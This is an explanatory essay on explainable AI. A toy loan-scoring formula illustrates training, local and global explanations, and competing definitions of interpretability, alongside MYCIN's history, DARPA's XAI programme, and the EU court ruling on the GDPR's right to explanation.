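# Explainable AI: what it is, what it is for, and what explaining a prediction requires

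## How a trained model makes a prediction

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to help people understand why an AI system gave a particular output. The output might be a diagnosis or a bank's refusal of a loan, and the person asking might be a patient, a loan officer or the engineer who maintains the system. Most of the systems people ask about today contain a model that a computer has fitted to data, whereas older programs contained instructions that a person had written. How such a model works determines what there is to explain, and a very small example is enough to illustrate most of this.

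### A lender's score

A *model*, in this sense, is a mathematical function: numbers go in and a number comes out. Suppose a lender uses one to score loan applications. The numbers that go in are *features*, each of them one item of information about the applicant, and this lender uses three. I is the applicant's income in thousands of euros, M is the number of payments the applicant has missed in the past, and L is 1 if the applicant already has a loan and 0 if not. The model combines them into a score, s:

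s = 50 + I − 10M − 5ML

The lender approves every application that scores 70 or more and refuses the rest.

An applicant with an income of 30,000 euros, one missed payment and an existing loan has I = 30, M = 1 and L = 1. The score is 50 + 30 − 10 − 5 = 65, which is five points short, so the lender refuses the loan. A model's output for one input is called a *prediction*. Here, the prediction is the score of 65 and the resulting refusal. Researchers use the word even when nobody is forecasting anything, such as when a model labels a photograph as a cat.

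The last term of the formula multiplies two features together, so it is zero unless the applicant has both a loan and a missed payment. An existing loan therefore does not lower the score of someone who has always paid on time, but it increases the deduction for each missed payment from 10 points to 15. Statisticians call this an interaction. Our applicant loses five points through it, and those points cannot be attributed to either feature alone. Large models contain enormous numbers of interactions.

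The 50, the 10, the 5 and an unwritten 1 in front of I are the formula's *parameters*. Unlike the features, they are the same for every applicant. In a learned model, a program finds the parameters instead of a person picking them. This process is called *training*. The lender collects records of past borrowers, each with the three features and a grade for how well the borrower repaid. The program then searches for parameter values that bring the formula's outputs close to those grades.

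The search usually proceeds by small corrections. Suppose that partway through training the penalty for a missed payment is 4 points, and the other parameters already have their final values. One past borrower had an income of 20,000 euros, two missed payments, no other loan and a repayment grade of 50. The formula gives 50 + 20 − 8 = 62, which is 12 points too high. Raising the penalty to 5 lowers the output to 60 and the error to 10. For this borrower, the error disappears when the penalty reaches 10. In practice, the program corrects all the parameters together, over many records, and stops when further changes barely reduce the error.

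Training produces four numbers. The procedure measured only whether a larger penalty for missed payments reduced the error, not why people with missed payments repay less well. Missed payments may go with unstable work or carelessness, or a billing fault at one bank may have put false entries into the records. Any of these could have produced the same penalty of 10, and the number doesn't show which did. Using the model doesn't supply a reason either, since the function only multiplies, adds and returns 65. A loan officer can look at the formula and compose a reason for the refusal, but the function's output does not include one.

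The same holds for much larger models. Gunning and Aha give an example in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, an article on a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. A network receives a photograph and outputs only the label "cat" and a probability of 0.93.

The missing reason matters little in this example, because the model has only four parameters and anyone who has the formula can redo the sum. The example is this small so that a reader can check any explanation of it by hand. Real models have anywhere from thousands to billions of parameters. In a deep neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, the features pass through a series of layers, each made up of many simple units. Each unit adds up the outputs of the layer before it, giving some more weight than others, then transforms the total and passes it on. The weights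 are the parameters. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field, describe such networks as having hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, and large language models are now far larger.

Every step in a network is still arithmetic of the kind that produced the 65. But a single prediction involves millions of multiplications, and none of them is labelled "missed payments". This is why people often claim that a learned function needs a separate method to explain it.

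### One prediction or the whole model

A *local* explanation covers a single prediction. For the refused applicant's score of 65, it would be that the missed payment, together with the existing loan, took away 15 points, and an income of 30,000 euros was not enough to make up for it. A *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour over all the applicants it might score. For the lender's model, it would be roughly that each additional thousand euros of income adds a point and each missed payment removes 10 points, or 15 if the applicant already has a loan. A loan by itself doesn't change the score.

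It is easy to mistake an explanation of one prediction for a description of how the model treats everyone. Suppose a second applicant has an income of 15,000 euros, an existing loan and no missed payments. The score is again 50 + 15 = 65, and the lender again refuses, but the local explanation is different because the loan and the payment record took nothing off this score. Somebody who had heard only the first applicant's explanation might wrongly conclude that having a loan lowers everyone's score.

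With a model this small, the global account is enough to answer every local question, since one can put any applicant's numbers into the formula. For a model with millions of parameters, nobody has a global account that is both complete and short enough to read. An explanation of one prediction may then be all that a person gets, and it is easy to overestimate how much it explains about the rest of the model's behaviour. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the slides that introduced the DARPA programme to prospective research teams, Gunning (2016) listed a user's understanding of individual decisions and of the overall model as separate things to measure.

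### From written rules to learned functions

Programs that could explain their outputs existed before the term "explainable AI". In the 1970s and 1980s, much of the work in AI went into expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. People wrote these rules, usually after long sessions with the specialists. The best-known example is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. Under one of its rules, a negative Gram stain (a test of how an organism takes up a dye) and a round shape under the microscope were together "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that the organism was *Neisseria*.

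MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's own account, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. In 1973 Anthony Gorry, who worked on a medical program at MIT, argued in print that experts would need such a program to explain the reasons for its actions in terms a physician could understand. The MYCIN group took this argument seriously, and over the next two years Randall Davis replaced the original command with two new ones, WHY and HOW.

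Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce a consultation that uses the WHY and HOW commands in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revised version of a 1977 paper. The program displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The screen then shows rule 37, along with three facts about the organism that are already established. Under this rule, if the infection also did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY brings up the next rule in the chain, rule 3, which uses the family to work out the organism's identity. HOW follows the chain in the other direction, from a conclusion back to its evidence. When the physician asks how the program established the result of the Gram stain, the screen shows that the physician supplied it in answer to question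 11.

Two design decisions let MYCIN explain its reasoning. First, during each consultation it built a "history tree", a record of every goal it had pursued, the rules it had tried for that goal, and whether each rule had succeeded or failed. It answered WHY questions by moving up the tree and HOW questions by moving down it. Second, the rules were made from only 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could translate a rule by filling in blanks. MYCIN could also answer general questions that did not concern a particular patient, such as how it decides that an organism might be a streptococcus, so in effect it offered both local and global explanations.

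The physician who read rule 37 was reading a translation of the rule that the program was applying. A trained network has no such rules to translate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts the symbolic AI that dominated from about the 1950s to the 1980s, which worked on representations that people could read, with deep networks, which store what they have learned in their weights.

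The older systems had limits, though. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review prepared for the DARPA programme, quotes a MYCIN rule by which an infected patient who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. MYCIN could display the rule but could not explain what living in the valley has to do with fungus, because the rule's writers had not included that information. By the mid-1980s researchers considered a replay of the rules an inadequate explanation, and some called the belief that it was adequate a myth. MYCIN also faced obstacles unrelated to explanation, since a consultation took 20 minutes and the wards had no computer terminals.

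Expert systems peaked in the 1990s at 17.42% of machine-learning publications, according to *Innovation and Word Usage Patterns in Machine Learning* (2023), and then declined. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) attributes the decline to the difficulty of collecting rules from specialists, who often cannot put what they know into words. Gunning and Aha add that the older systems proved too brittle for the complexity of the real world. Learned models did not need anyone to write down the rules. Research on explanation shrank along with expert systems, and Mueller and colleagues call the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "Explainability Winter".

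The abbreviation XAI dates from that winter. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* traces it to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004), which described a training game for the US Army. The player commanded an infantry company of about 120 simulated soldiers. In the replay after a mission, the player could click on a soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what the soldier's platoon was doing. The system closely resembles MYCIN, which the paper names among its inspirations, in that people supplied its knowledge themselves. The soldiers' behaviour came largely from a hierarchy of tasks that the developers had written, in which clearing a building breaks down into clearing its floors and then its rooms.

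Interest in explainable AI returned in the 2010s with the success of deep learning. Mueller and colleagues give two reasons: users could not tell how the new systems reached their decisions, and often the developers could not either, which had seldom been a problem with hand-written rules. In August 2016, Gunning presented DARPA's plans with a diagram in which a learning process uses training data to produce a "learned function". The function gives the user a decision or recommendation, and the diagram lists the questions the user still has, from "Why did you do that?" to "How do I correct an error?"

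The programme started in May 2017 and was planned to last four years. Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. According to Gunning and Aha, the twelfth team started by asking what has to happen for a person to be satisfied with an explanation of how a complex system works, and with an explanation of why it acted as it did in a given situation. The first half of this question is again global and the second local.

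The name of DARPA's programme, XAI, caught on. When Barredo Arrieta and colleagues searched a large database of publications in December 2019, they found that interest in techniques for explaining AI models had spread among researchers only from 2017. Some people came to avoid the abbreviation, however. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) uses "explainable AI" because "XAI" had come to suggest DARPA's programme in particular.

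## What "explainable", "interpretable" and "transparent" mean

Neither the abbreviation nor the words behind it have a settled meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noticed that machine-learning papers often called a model interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), machine-learning researchers had also given "explanation" a new meaning, quite different from its established one in law, philosophy and cognitive science. Definitions in the literature differ so much that one makes every neural network explainable already, while another excludes almost all large networks.

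### Understanding the cause of a decision

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of what philosophers and psychologists have found out about explanation, defines the interpretability of a model as "the degree to which an observer can understand the ...". Miller credits this definition to a survey by Biran and Cotton (2017), *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, and uses "explainability" to mean the same thing. An observer can reach this understanding through an explanation, or because the model's decisions are easy to understand in the first place.

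The wording seems to have changed between Biran and Cotton's version and Miller's. Biran and Cotton, as quoted in Beisbart and Räz's *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022), call a system interpretable if people can understand its operations, "either through introspection or through a produced explanation". That definition concerns how the system works in general, while Miller's concerns a single decision and comes in degrees. By Miller's definition, a lender's model could be somewhat interpretable to a refused applicant who doesn't know how it treats anyone else.

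By Miller's definition, the lender's model is about as interpretable as a model can be, since anyone who can multiply can trace the refusal to the numbers behind it. A large neural network is not very interpretable, at least until somebody supplies an explanation. A better explanation would make the network more interpretable without changing the network itself.

"The cause of a decision" is an unclear phrase because a decision can have several causes. Under the first account of causation that Miller reviews, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. The refused applicant scored 65 and needed 70. Without the missed payment, the score would have been 80. Without the loan, it would have been 70, and an income of 35,000 euros instead of 30,000 would also have brought it to 70. Each of the three features therefore counts as a cause, and the definition gives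 no basis for choosing among them. People usually choose one or two anyway, a habit that Miller covers in discussing everyday explanation.

These are also only the causes inside the model. Outside it, the training records caused the penalty for a missed payment to be 10 points, and a billing error may have put the missed payment in the applicant's file. Lipton describes a real model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Patients with asthma died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A doctor who mistook the cause of the prediction for a cause of survival might give these patients less care.

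"Understand" also needs a measure. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) compares the problem to schooling, where exams test what pupils have understood. An exam on the lender's model could involve predicting the outcome for a new applicant with an income of 40,000 euros, two missed payments and an existing loan. The correct score is 50 + 40 − 20 − 10 = 60, a refusal. Someone who had concluded from the first applicant's case that a poor record and a loan together lower the score by a flat 15 points would answer 75, an approval. A question about an applicant with one missed payment would not have revealed this mistake.

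Such tests are easy to get wrong. If the lender refuses nine applicants in ten, a person who always answers "refused" will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Someone with long experience may also predict the model well and still not know how it works. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure understanding objectively, and suggest measuring how far a method simplifies the model, for example by counting the parameters that remain. That count is easy to obtain, but it describes the model, not the person's understanding. They also accept that it is little help with pictures or explanations in words.

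### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton starts from the model instead of the observer. He separates *transparency*, which concerns how a model works, from *post-hoc explanation*, which extracts further information from a trained model. He divides transparency into three levels.

*Simulatability* applies to the model as a whole. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. For the lender's model, this takes under a minute. At one multiplication a second without a break, a person would need eleven and a half days for a neural network with a million weights and nearly 32 years for one with a billion, assuming the network uses each weight once.

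Lipton notes that a model can be large even when each prediction takes only a short calculation. A decision tree, for example, reaches its prediction through a chain of yes-or-no questions. A tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million end points, so a person could easily follow one prediction but not survey the whole tree.

*One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, an online essay, raises the objection to simulatability that a person can only step through a model that performs at human level or below. This seems too strong. A loan officer can work through the lender's formula by hand, and the formula may still predict repayment better than the officer's own judgement. Simulatability limits how much calculation a model can do, and how much this reduces accuracy will vary from task to task.

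Access to every number in a network isn't enough for simulatability either. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, written around 2018, point out that one can print all of a network's weights and the outputs of its units. The printout would accurately record how the network reached its decision, but nobody could use it except for the most trivial problems.

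*Decomposability* requires each part of a model, whether an input, a parameter or a calculation, to have a meaning that a person can grasp. Every parameter in the lender's model has one. The 10, for example, is the deduction for a missed payment. In a large network, an input may have a clear meaning, such as the brightness of one pixel, but an individual weight deep inside usually doesn't.

Lipton warns that the meaning of a parameter can be fragile even in a simple model. The association between vaccination and the risk of flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age or a weak immune system. The same problem affects the lender's model. Suppose that half of all borrowers have an existing loan, regardless of their income and payment record, and that the lender retrains the model without that feature. The penalty for a missed payment would rise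 from 10 points to about 12.5, although the borrowers had not changed. The 10 points therefore can't be taken as the harm done by a missed payment.

*Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure. For linear models, which add up weighted features, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single best solution. The lender's formula counts as linear despite its interaction, because the score is still a weighted sum of income, missed payments and the product of missed payments and loan. Deep networks have no comparable guarantee, and Lipton wrote in 2016 that researchers did not understand why the procedures for training them worked so well.

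A model can have one of these properties and lack another, so Lipton disputes the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with thousands of features is not simulatable. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs features that specialists have heavily processed, and it may then no longer be decomposable either. A compact network could be easier to follow than a huge linear model or a very deep tree.

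Post-hoc explanations don't require any of this. Without access to the formula, a separate program could resubmit the refused applicant's details without the missed payment, detect that the score rises to 80, and report that the missed payment made the difference. Other post-hoc explanations show similar past cases, highlight parts of an image or put reasons into words. Lipton observes that people are interpretable only in this way, since they can give reasons for their decisions but cannot show how their brains arrived at them. He also warns that a post-hoc explanation can be plausible but misleading.

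### "Interpretable" against "explainable"

Miller treats "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms, but many researchers do not. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) lists six works that equate the words and eight that distinguish them. It counts Lipton among those who distinguish them but elsewhere cites him for using them interchangeably, which suggests that the literature is hard to sort this way.

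The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws the sharpest distinction between "interpretable" and "explainable". In Rudin's usage, as Graziani and colleagues summarise it, an interpretable model has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or keeps it consistent with what people know about the subject. An explainable model is a black box with an explanation added afterwards, which may not match what the black box computes. The lender's formula is therefore interpretable, while a large network with an explanation program attached is merely explainable, which in this usage is a criticism. One can adopt these definitions without accepting Rudin's argument for preferring interpretable models, and vice versa.

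In the narrow sense, an *interpretable model* is one that its intended reader can follow directly. An *opaque model*, or black box, is one whose route from input to output a person cannot follow. A *post-hoc method* is a separate procedure that someone applies to a trained model to explain it. The narrow sense of "interpretable" is useful because it describes a property that no such procedure can add to a model.

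In *What is Interpretability?*, the philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) define the terms differently. They apply four established accounts of scientific explanation to neural networks and conclude that the networks are already explainable. In the oldest account, an explanation is a valid argument from laws and particular facts to the event in question. The lender's formula and the applicant's details together imply a score of 65. In the same way, all the weights of a network and the values of an input imply its output. The second argument is much longer, but its length doesn't make it invalid. According to Erasmus and colleagues, a larger model is harder to understand but no less explainable. They use "interpretation" only for turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand.

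Beisbart and Räz find this distinction rather arbitrary. Computer scientists work hard to make models explainable, which suggests they mean something less trivial by the word, and they normally want to understand a model rather than interpret an explanation. Beisbart and Räz would treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms and define both in terms of understanding. The disagreement is mostly about words, since both sides accept that a complete account of a large network's arithmetic exists and that people cannot understand it. But Erasmus and colleagues show that Sheh and Monteath's useless printout would satisfy a demand for "an explanation", taken literally.

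### Explainable to whom, and in what respect

An engineer may understand more of a lender's formula than an applicant the lender has refused. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define an AI system as explainable to a particular audience if it gives that audience reasons or details that make its workings easy to understand. They describe interpretability as passive, meaning how much sense a model makes to a human observer, and explainability as active, meaning something the model or its makers do. Their glossary blurs this distinction by defining interpretability as an ability to explain. By their definition, the lender's formula alone is interpretable to the engineer, but the lender's system becomes explainable to the applicant only when it also produces something like "your missed payment and your existing loan took off 15 points". A large network would need to produce a similar explanation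 for both the engineer and the applicant.

Software researchers have worked out this dependence more fully. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) defines a system as explainable only with respect to some matter and some target group. It also requires that something can actually produce the explanation, whether the system itself, another system or a human expert. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith published a related definition in 2021, which arc42, a website on software quality, reproduces. Under their definition, a system is explainable in a given aspect, to a given addressee and in a given context, exactly when some explainer can provide information that enables the addressee to understand that aspect.

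Applied to the lender, this might mean that the model is explainable to this applicant, with respect to this refusal, in a ten-minute appointment, because a loan officer can go through the sum. The loan officer may not be able to explain another aspect, such as why a missed payment deducts 10 points rather than 8. A large network can also be explainable in one respect and not in another. An engineer can easily tell an applicant which features the network receives, but perhaps not how its layers combine them.

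The claim "our system is explainable" is incomplete unless it is clear what is explainable and to whom. A company could make the claim true by choosing its own engineers as the audience, even if the people whose applications it refuses understand nothing. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* anticipates that each field will eventually settle what must be explainable to whom, and that "explainable" alone could then refer to that standard.

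Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, tried to turn a definition of this kind into a test. They define an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and purpose. A model is explainable if such a representation exists, is accurate, uses language the audience understands and achieves its purpose. The test is to divide the model into parts, state what each part does, give evidence for each statement, and then do the same for the way the parts combine. A model that has been through the whole process is *explained*, and one that could go through it is *explainable*.

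The lender's model passes easily because a few short statements cover its parts and how they combine. Merry and colleagues also carried out the process for PREDICT, a model with 12 predictors and three interactions that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use to estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke. A linear model with 10,000 features probably fails unless its features fall into meaningful groups. Each feature is easy to describe, but an audience learns almost nothing from being told that all 10,000 are added together.

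Merry and colleagues' argument that dense neural networks fail their test is weaker. They calculate that a small network with 336 connections has about 1.4 × 10<sup>101</sup> possible subsets of connections, too many to search for meaningful parts. But a linear model with 336 features has just as many subsets, and nobody needs to search them because the obvious division works. The number of subsets matters only if a network has no such obvious division, and even then a search may succeed by means other than brute force. Merry and colleagues also describe the test as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it could still be explainable.

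The test also concerns only the model, so a model can pass and still be wrong about the world. The lender's model would be wrong in this way if billing errors had produced its penalty for missed payments.

### Proposals from 2026

Several papers from 2026 keep the dependence on a recipient and add further conditions. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) uses a formal pattern from earlier work. An addressee A has a model of the system, M<sub>A</sub>, and beliefs about the situation, B<sub>A</sub>, and meets an event T that these don't account for. An explanation X is what has to be added to the beliefs for the event to follow:

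M<sub>A</sub>, B<sub>A</sub> + X ⊨ T

Suppose an applicant knows the lender's formula but believes that their payment record is clean. They expect a score of 80 and are refused. The explanation is that their file contains one missed payment, for which the formula gives 65. Repeating the formula wouldn't explain the refusal to them, because they already know it. An explanation has to supply the information that the person lacks and that, together with what they already know, implies the result, although they may still not draw that conclusion.

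*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier relational definitions and merges them. The merged definition allows one system to explain another, and it includes a goal, such as trust. The paper then adds stricter requirements that the information be provably correct and that it measurably improve the recipient's understanding. It justifies the first on the grounds that engineers build such systems from models, from which one can deduce correct explanations. This reasoning fits the paper's running example, a coffee machine, better than it fits a trained network, because nobody specified what the network's weights should do.

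Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, distinguishes interpretation, which is making sense of something, from explanation, which is trying to make sense of it for somebody else. This leads to five separate capacities, concerning the data, the model, the result, the post-hoc analysis and the explanation itself. The lender's formula is simple, for example, but its data would be hard to interpret if it were unclear whether a payment that arrived a day late counts as missed. Zhong treats whether the recipient understands as an empirical question, which displaying information about a model cannot settle.

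Researchers have not agreed on the vocabulary. Zhong finds that some still hold that interpretability makes a model explainable, some that explainability makes it interpretable, and some that the two words mean the same thing. Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation has to be true. Leue and colleagues require proof. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) holds that every explanation is "wrong" in a sense, because it is useful only if it simplifies. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues go further. They define explainable AI as the use of a second, approximate model or a measure of each feature's importance, and argue that this second account must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because if it were completely faithful, the original model would no longer be a black box.

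Both strict definitions decide in advance whether an explanation is true, which should depend on evidence. One counts only proven explanations, so no explanation can be false. The other defines explainable AI as untrue to the model, so there is no point in checking. It is simpler to use "explanation" for both good and bad attempts, and to ask separately about *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation correctly describes how the model reached its prediction.

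### Explanation and justification

A faithful explanation of a decision doesn't necessarily show that the decision was right. Miller, following Biran and Cotton, calls an account of why a decision is good a *justification*, and notes that it need not describe how anyone reached the decision. "People with missed payments and other debts often fail to repay, so it was prudent to refuse" is a justification, and would support the refusal equally well if the lender had decided by tossing a coin. "The missed payment and the loan took off 15 points" is an explanation, and would still be true if the missed payment was a billing error and the refusal was therefore unjustified.

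In everyday language, people don't distinguish explanations from justifications. *Asking Why in AI* gives the common definition of an explanation as "a reason or justification given for an action or belief". Lipton illustrates the danger with university admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality. People took these justifications for explanations, but they often disguised discrimination by race or gender.

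Justifications can still be useful. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) used knowledge of the subject to generate justifications in ordinary language for people with no training in machine learning. In their experiment, these significantly helped people judge whether a prediction was accurate.

The difference also affects what the law should require. The European Union's data protection regulation mentions a right to an explanation of decisions made by algorithms. Beisbart and Räz think this right is meant to secure justification, because people affected by a decision want to know the reasons that support it. They add that giving those reasons still requires some explanation, but not a full account of how the model works. For example, the refused applicant can't dispute the missed payment without knowing that the lender counted it.

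## What explanations are wanted for, and whether testing would do instead

People want explanations for other reasons besides disputing a decision. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020), a survey that drew on advice from staff at the NatWest banking group, lists the people in and around a company who might ask for one. Data scientists want to debug a model, business owners want to know whether it suits the company's strategy, and risk analysts challenge it before they approve it. Regulators examine its reliability and its effect on customers, who want to know how decisions about them are made. An explanation that satisfies one of these people can be useless to another, even if both are asking about the same decision.

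### Six goals

| Goal | Who asks | The question | What must be true of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in the model | The engineer who maintains it | What produced this wrong prediction, and where else will the model go wrong? | It describes how the model really works, in as much technical detail as the repair requires |
| Judging whether to rely on one prediction | A loan officer or a doctor | Is this prediction likely to be right? | It gives the user a way to notice a bad prediction, in the time available |
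| Contesting a decision | The refused applicant, or a lawyer | What counted against me, and was it correct and lawful to use? | It names the information the model really used, in claims that the applicant can check |
| Getting a different outcome | The refused applicant | What would I have to change? | The change would alter the prediction, and this applicant is able to make it |
| Detecting discrimination | A regulator or an auditor | Does the model disadvantage some group without good reason? | It covers many people, and includes features that stand in for membership of a group |
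| Scientific discovery | A researcher | What does the model's pattern reveal about the world? | It is true of the model, and separate evidence confirms that it is true of the world |

An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs a different explanation of it from one who wants the same refusal reversed next time they apply. If the applicant's missed payment is a billing error, that is the fact to dispute, because correcting it brings the score to 80. If the applicant did miss the payment, they can't undo it, so useful advice would be to pay off the existing loan or earn 5,000 euros more a year. Either change brings the score to exactly 70.

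Such advice must also stay true until the applicant comes back. Suppose the applicant pays off the loan, but the lender has meanwhile retrained the model without the loan feature. Retraining raises the penalty for a missed payment to about 12.5 points. The new score is 50 + 30 − 12.5 = 67.5, and the lender refuses again.

Lenders also have a reason to keep the advice vague. Lipton points out that people can improve their credit rating by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. This lowers their debt ratio without making them more able to repay. Our applicant could pay off the loan by borrowing from a relative, which would add five points to the score but leave the applicant owing just as much.

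Lipton thinks an explanation used to dispute a decision should make claims that someone could show to be false, and that there should be a way to change the decision if they are. An applicant could produce a document that refutes "Your file contains one missed payment", but not one that refutes "Your overall profile was too weak".

A doctor or loan officer may have very little time to decide whether to follow a prediction. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, contrast a decision at a patient's bedside with the work of a scientist who can study a model's outputs for days. The person at the bedside needs some sign if this particular prediction is wrong. The sum behind the score of 65 doesn't provide one, because the arithmetic is just as correct for a bad prediction as for a good one. The sum becomes useful if the loan officer knows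 something missing from the model, such as that one bank's records contain false missed payments.

Lipton adds that it matters which cases a model gets wrong, not only how many. If its mistakes fall where people also make mistakes, handing the decisions over to it is not expected to make them worse. If it fails on cases that people find easy, having a person check its predictions may always help.

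An engineer looking for errors needs the model's actual reason. Sheh and Monteath imagine a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Highlighting the part of the image that mattered would show what the system reacted to. The people in charge would also want to know what in the training data led to the mistake, since that might help them predict where else the system would make it. For a service robot that has surprised its owner, Sheh and Monteath suggest that an explanation the owner is likely to accept may be better than a true one, as long as it fits the behaviour the owner will see. This seems risky even for a service robot because, as they also observe, users may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have received.

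Explanations of single refusals reveal very little about discrimination. Suppose a billing fault in one district adds a false missed payment to the files of 200 people, each with an income of 25,000 euros, no loan and an otherwise clean record. Their scores fall from 75 to 65, and the lender refuses all of them. The lender could truthfully tell each person that the missed payment on file took off ten points, and none of the 200 letters would look suspicious. Somebody would have to compare districts to find the problem. If most of the district's residents belong to one ethnic group, the lender will refuse that group more often, even though the model has no feature for ethnicity.

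In science, an explanation that is faithful to the model provides only a hypothesis, which an experiment then has to test. In one of Lipton's examples, a simple model might reveal a strong association between smoking and lung cancer. Smoking does cause lung cancer, but training would produce the same sort of parameter for two things that are associated only because they share a hidden cause.

### Goals that nobody can write down in full

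According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, people don't need explanations from a system if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied and validated it so thoroughly in real use that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples include programs that choose advertisements, sort mail by postal code or prevent aircraft collisions. Because a collision is serious, the last of these can only meet the second condition.

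They argue that the need arises from *incompleteness*, meaning that nobody has managed to state the whole goal in a form that a computer can optimise or a test can measure. Lipton makes a similar argument using the example of a hiring model. Its owner wants productive employees and also wants to act ethically and legally, but training can usually target only productivity. If the stated goal leaves something out, a model can meet that goal very well and still do something its owner would reject.

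Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be quantified. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a missile whose position is known only roughly. Engineers can put a number on the possible error and calculate with it. Likewise, if one in ten borrowers with a certain score will fail to repay, a lender can allow for this by charging more interest. But it cannot do the same for a bias that nobody has thought of, because it has no number to put into the calculation.

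They describe five situations in which goals are incomplete. In science the goal is knowledge, and nobody can specify in advance what it will be. In safety, engineers cannot list every circumstance in which a complex system might fail. In ethics, an idea such as fairness may be too abstract to encode, and even a developer who protects certain groups may overlook a bias. Researchers found gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software, though nobody had set out to build it in. Developers may also optimize a model for a substitute for the real goal, as when they design a clinical system to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the drug. Finally, two clearly stated goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case.

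The safety example and the ethics example involve different obstacles to testing, and the lender's model helps to separate them. If incomes run from 0 to 200,000 euros in whole thousands, and nobody has missed more than 20 payments, there are 201 × 21 × 2 = 8,442 possible applicants. A computer can score them all in less than a second. A picture of ten by ten pixels, each either black or white, has 2<sup>100</sup> possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and nobody could test them all. But even the complete list of 8,442 scores would not show whether the lender treats people fairly, because someone would still have to decide what a fair score is for each applicant.

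Doshi-Velez and Kim conclude that explanations are one way to make the effects of such gaps visible. This leaves open how often an explanation succeeds where other checks fail. Their account covers nearly every model that affects people, since hardly anyone can state in full what they want from a lending or hiring decision. They suggest, as a hypothesis for experiments to test, that the kind of explanation people need depends on which part of the goal is missing and how serious the gap is. For example, checking how a self-driving car handles a short list of dangerous situations is a different task from checking that it drives safely in cities.

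### Where the law requires an explanation

Some laws require explanations for certain decisions about people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this phrase requires.

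The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found CK's credit standing insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the logic of the assessment. The company objected that this was a trade secret, but lost in the Federal Administrative Court in 2019. It had given CK a score and a statement that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting", but the information CK received indicated a very good credit standing.

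Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more after losing, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK went to court again, and the court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose to CK. The expert's list consisted of the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to hand over other scores it had calculated by the same rule, from six months before CK's score to six months after, so that CK could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

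The Court reasoned from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, and they can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. A company must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, adds that they should understand how the company used that data.

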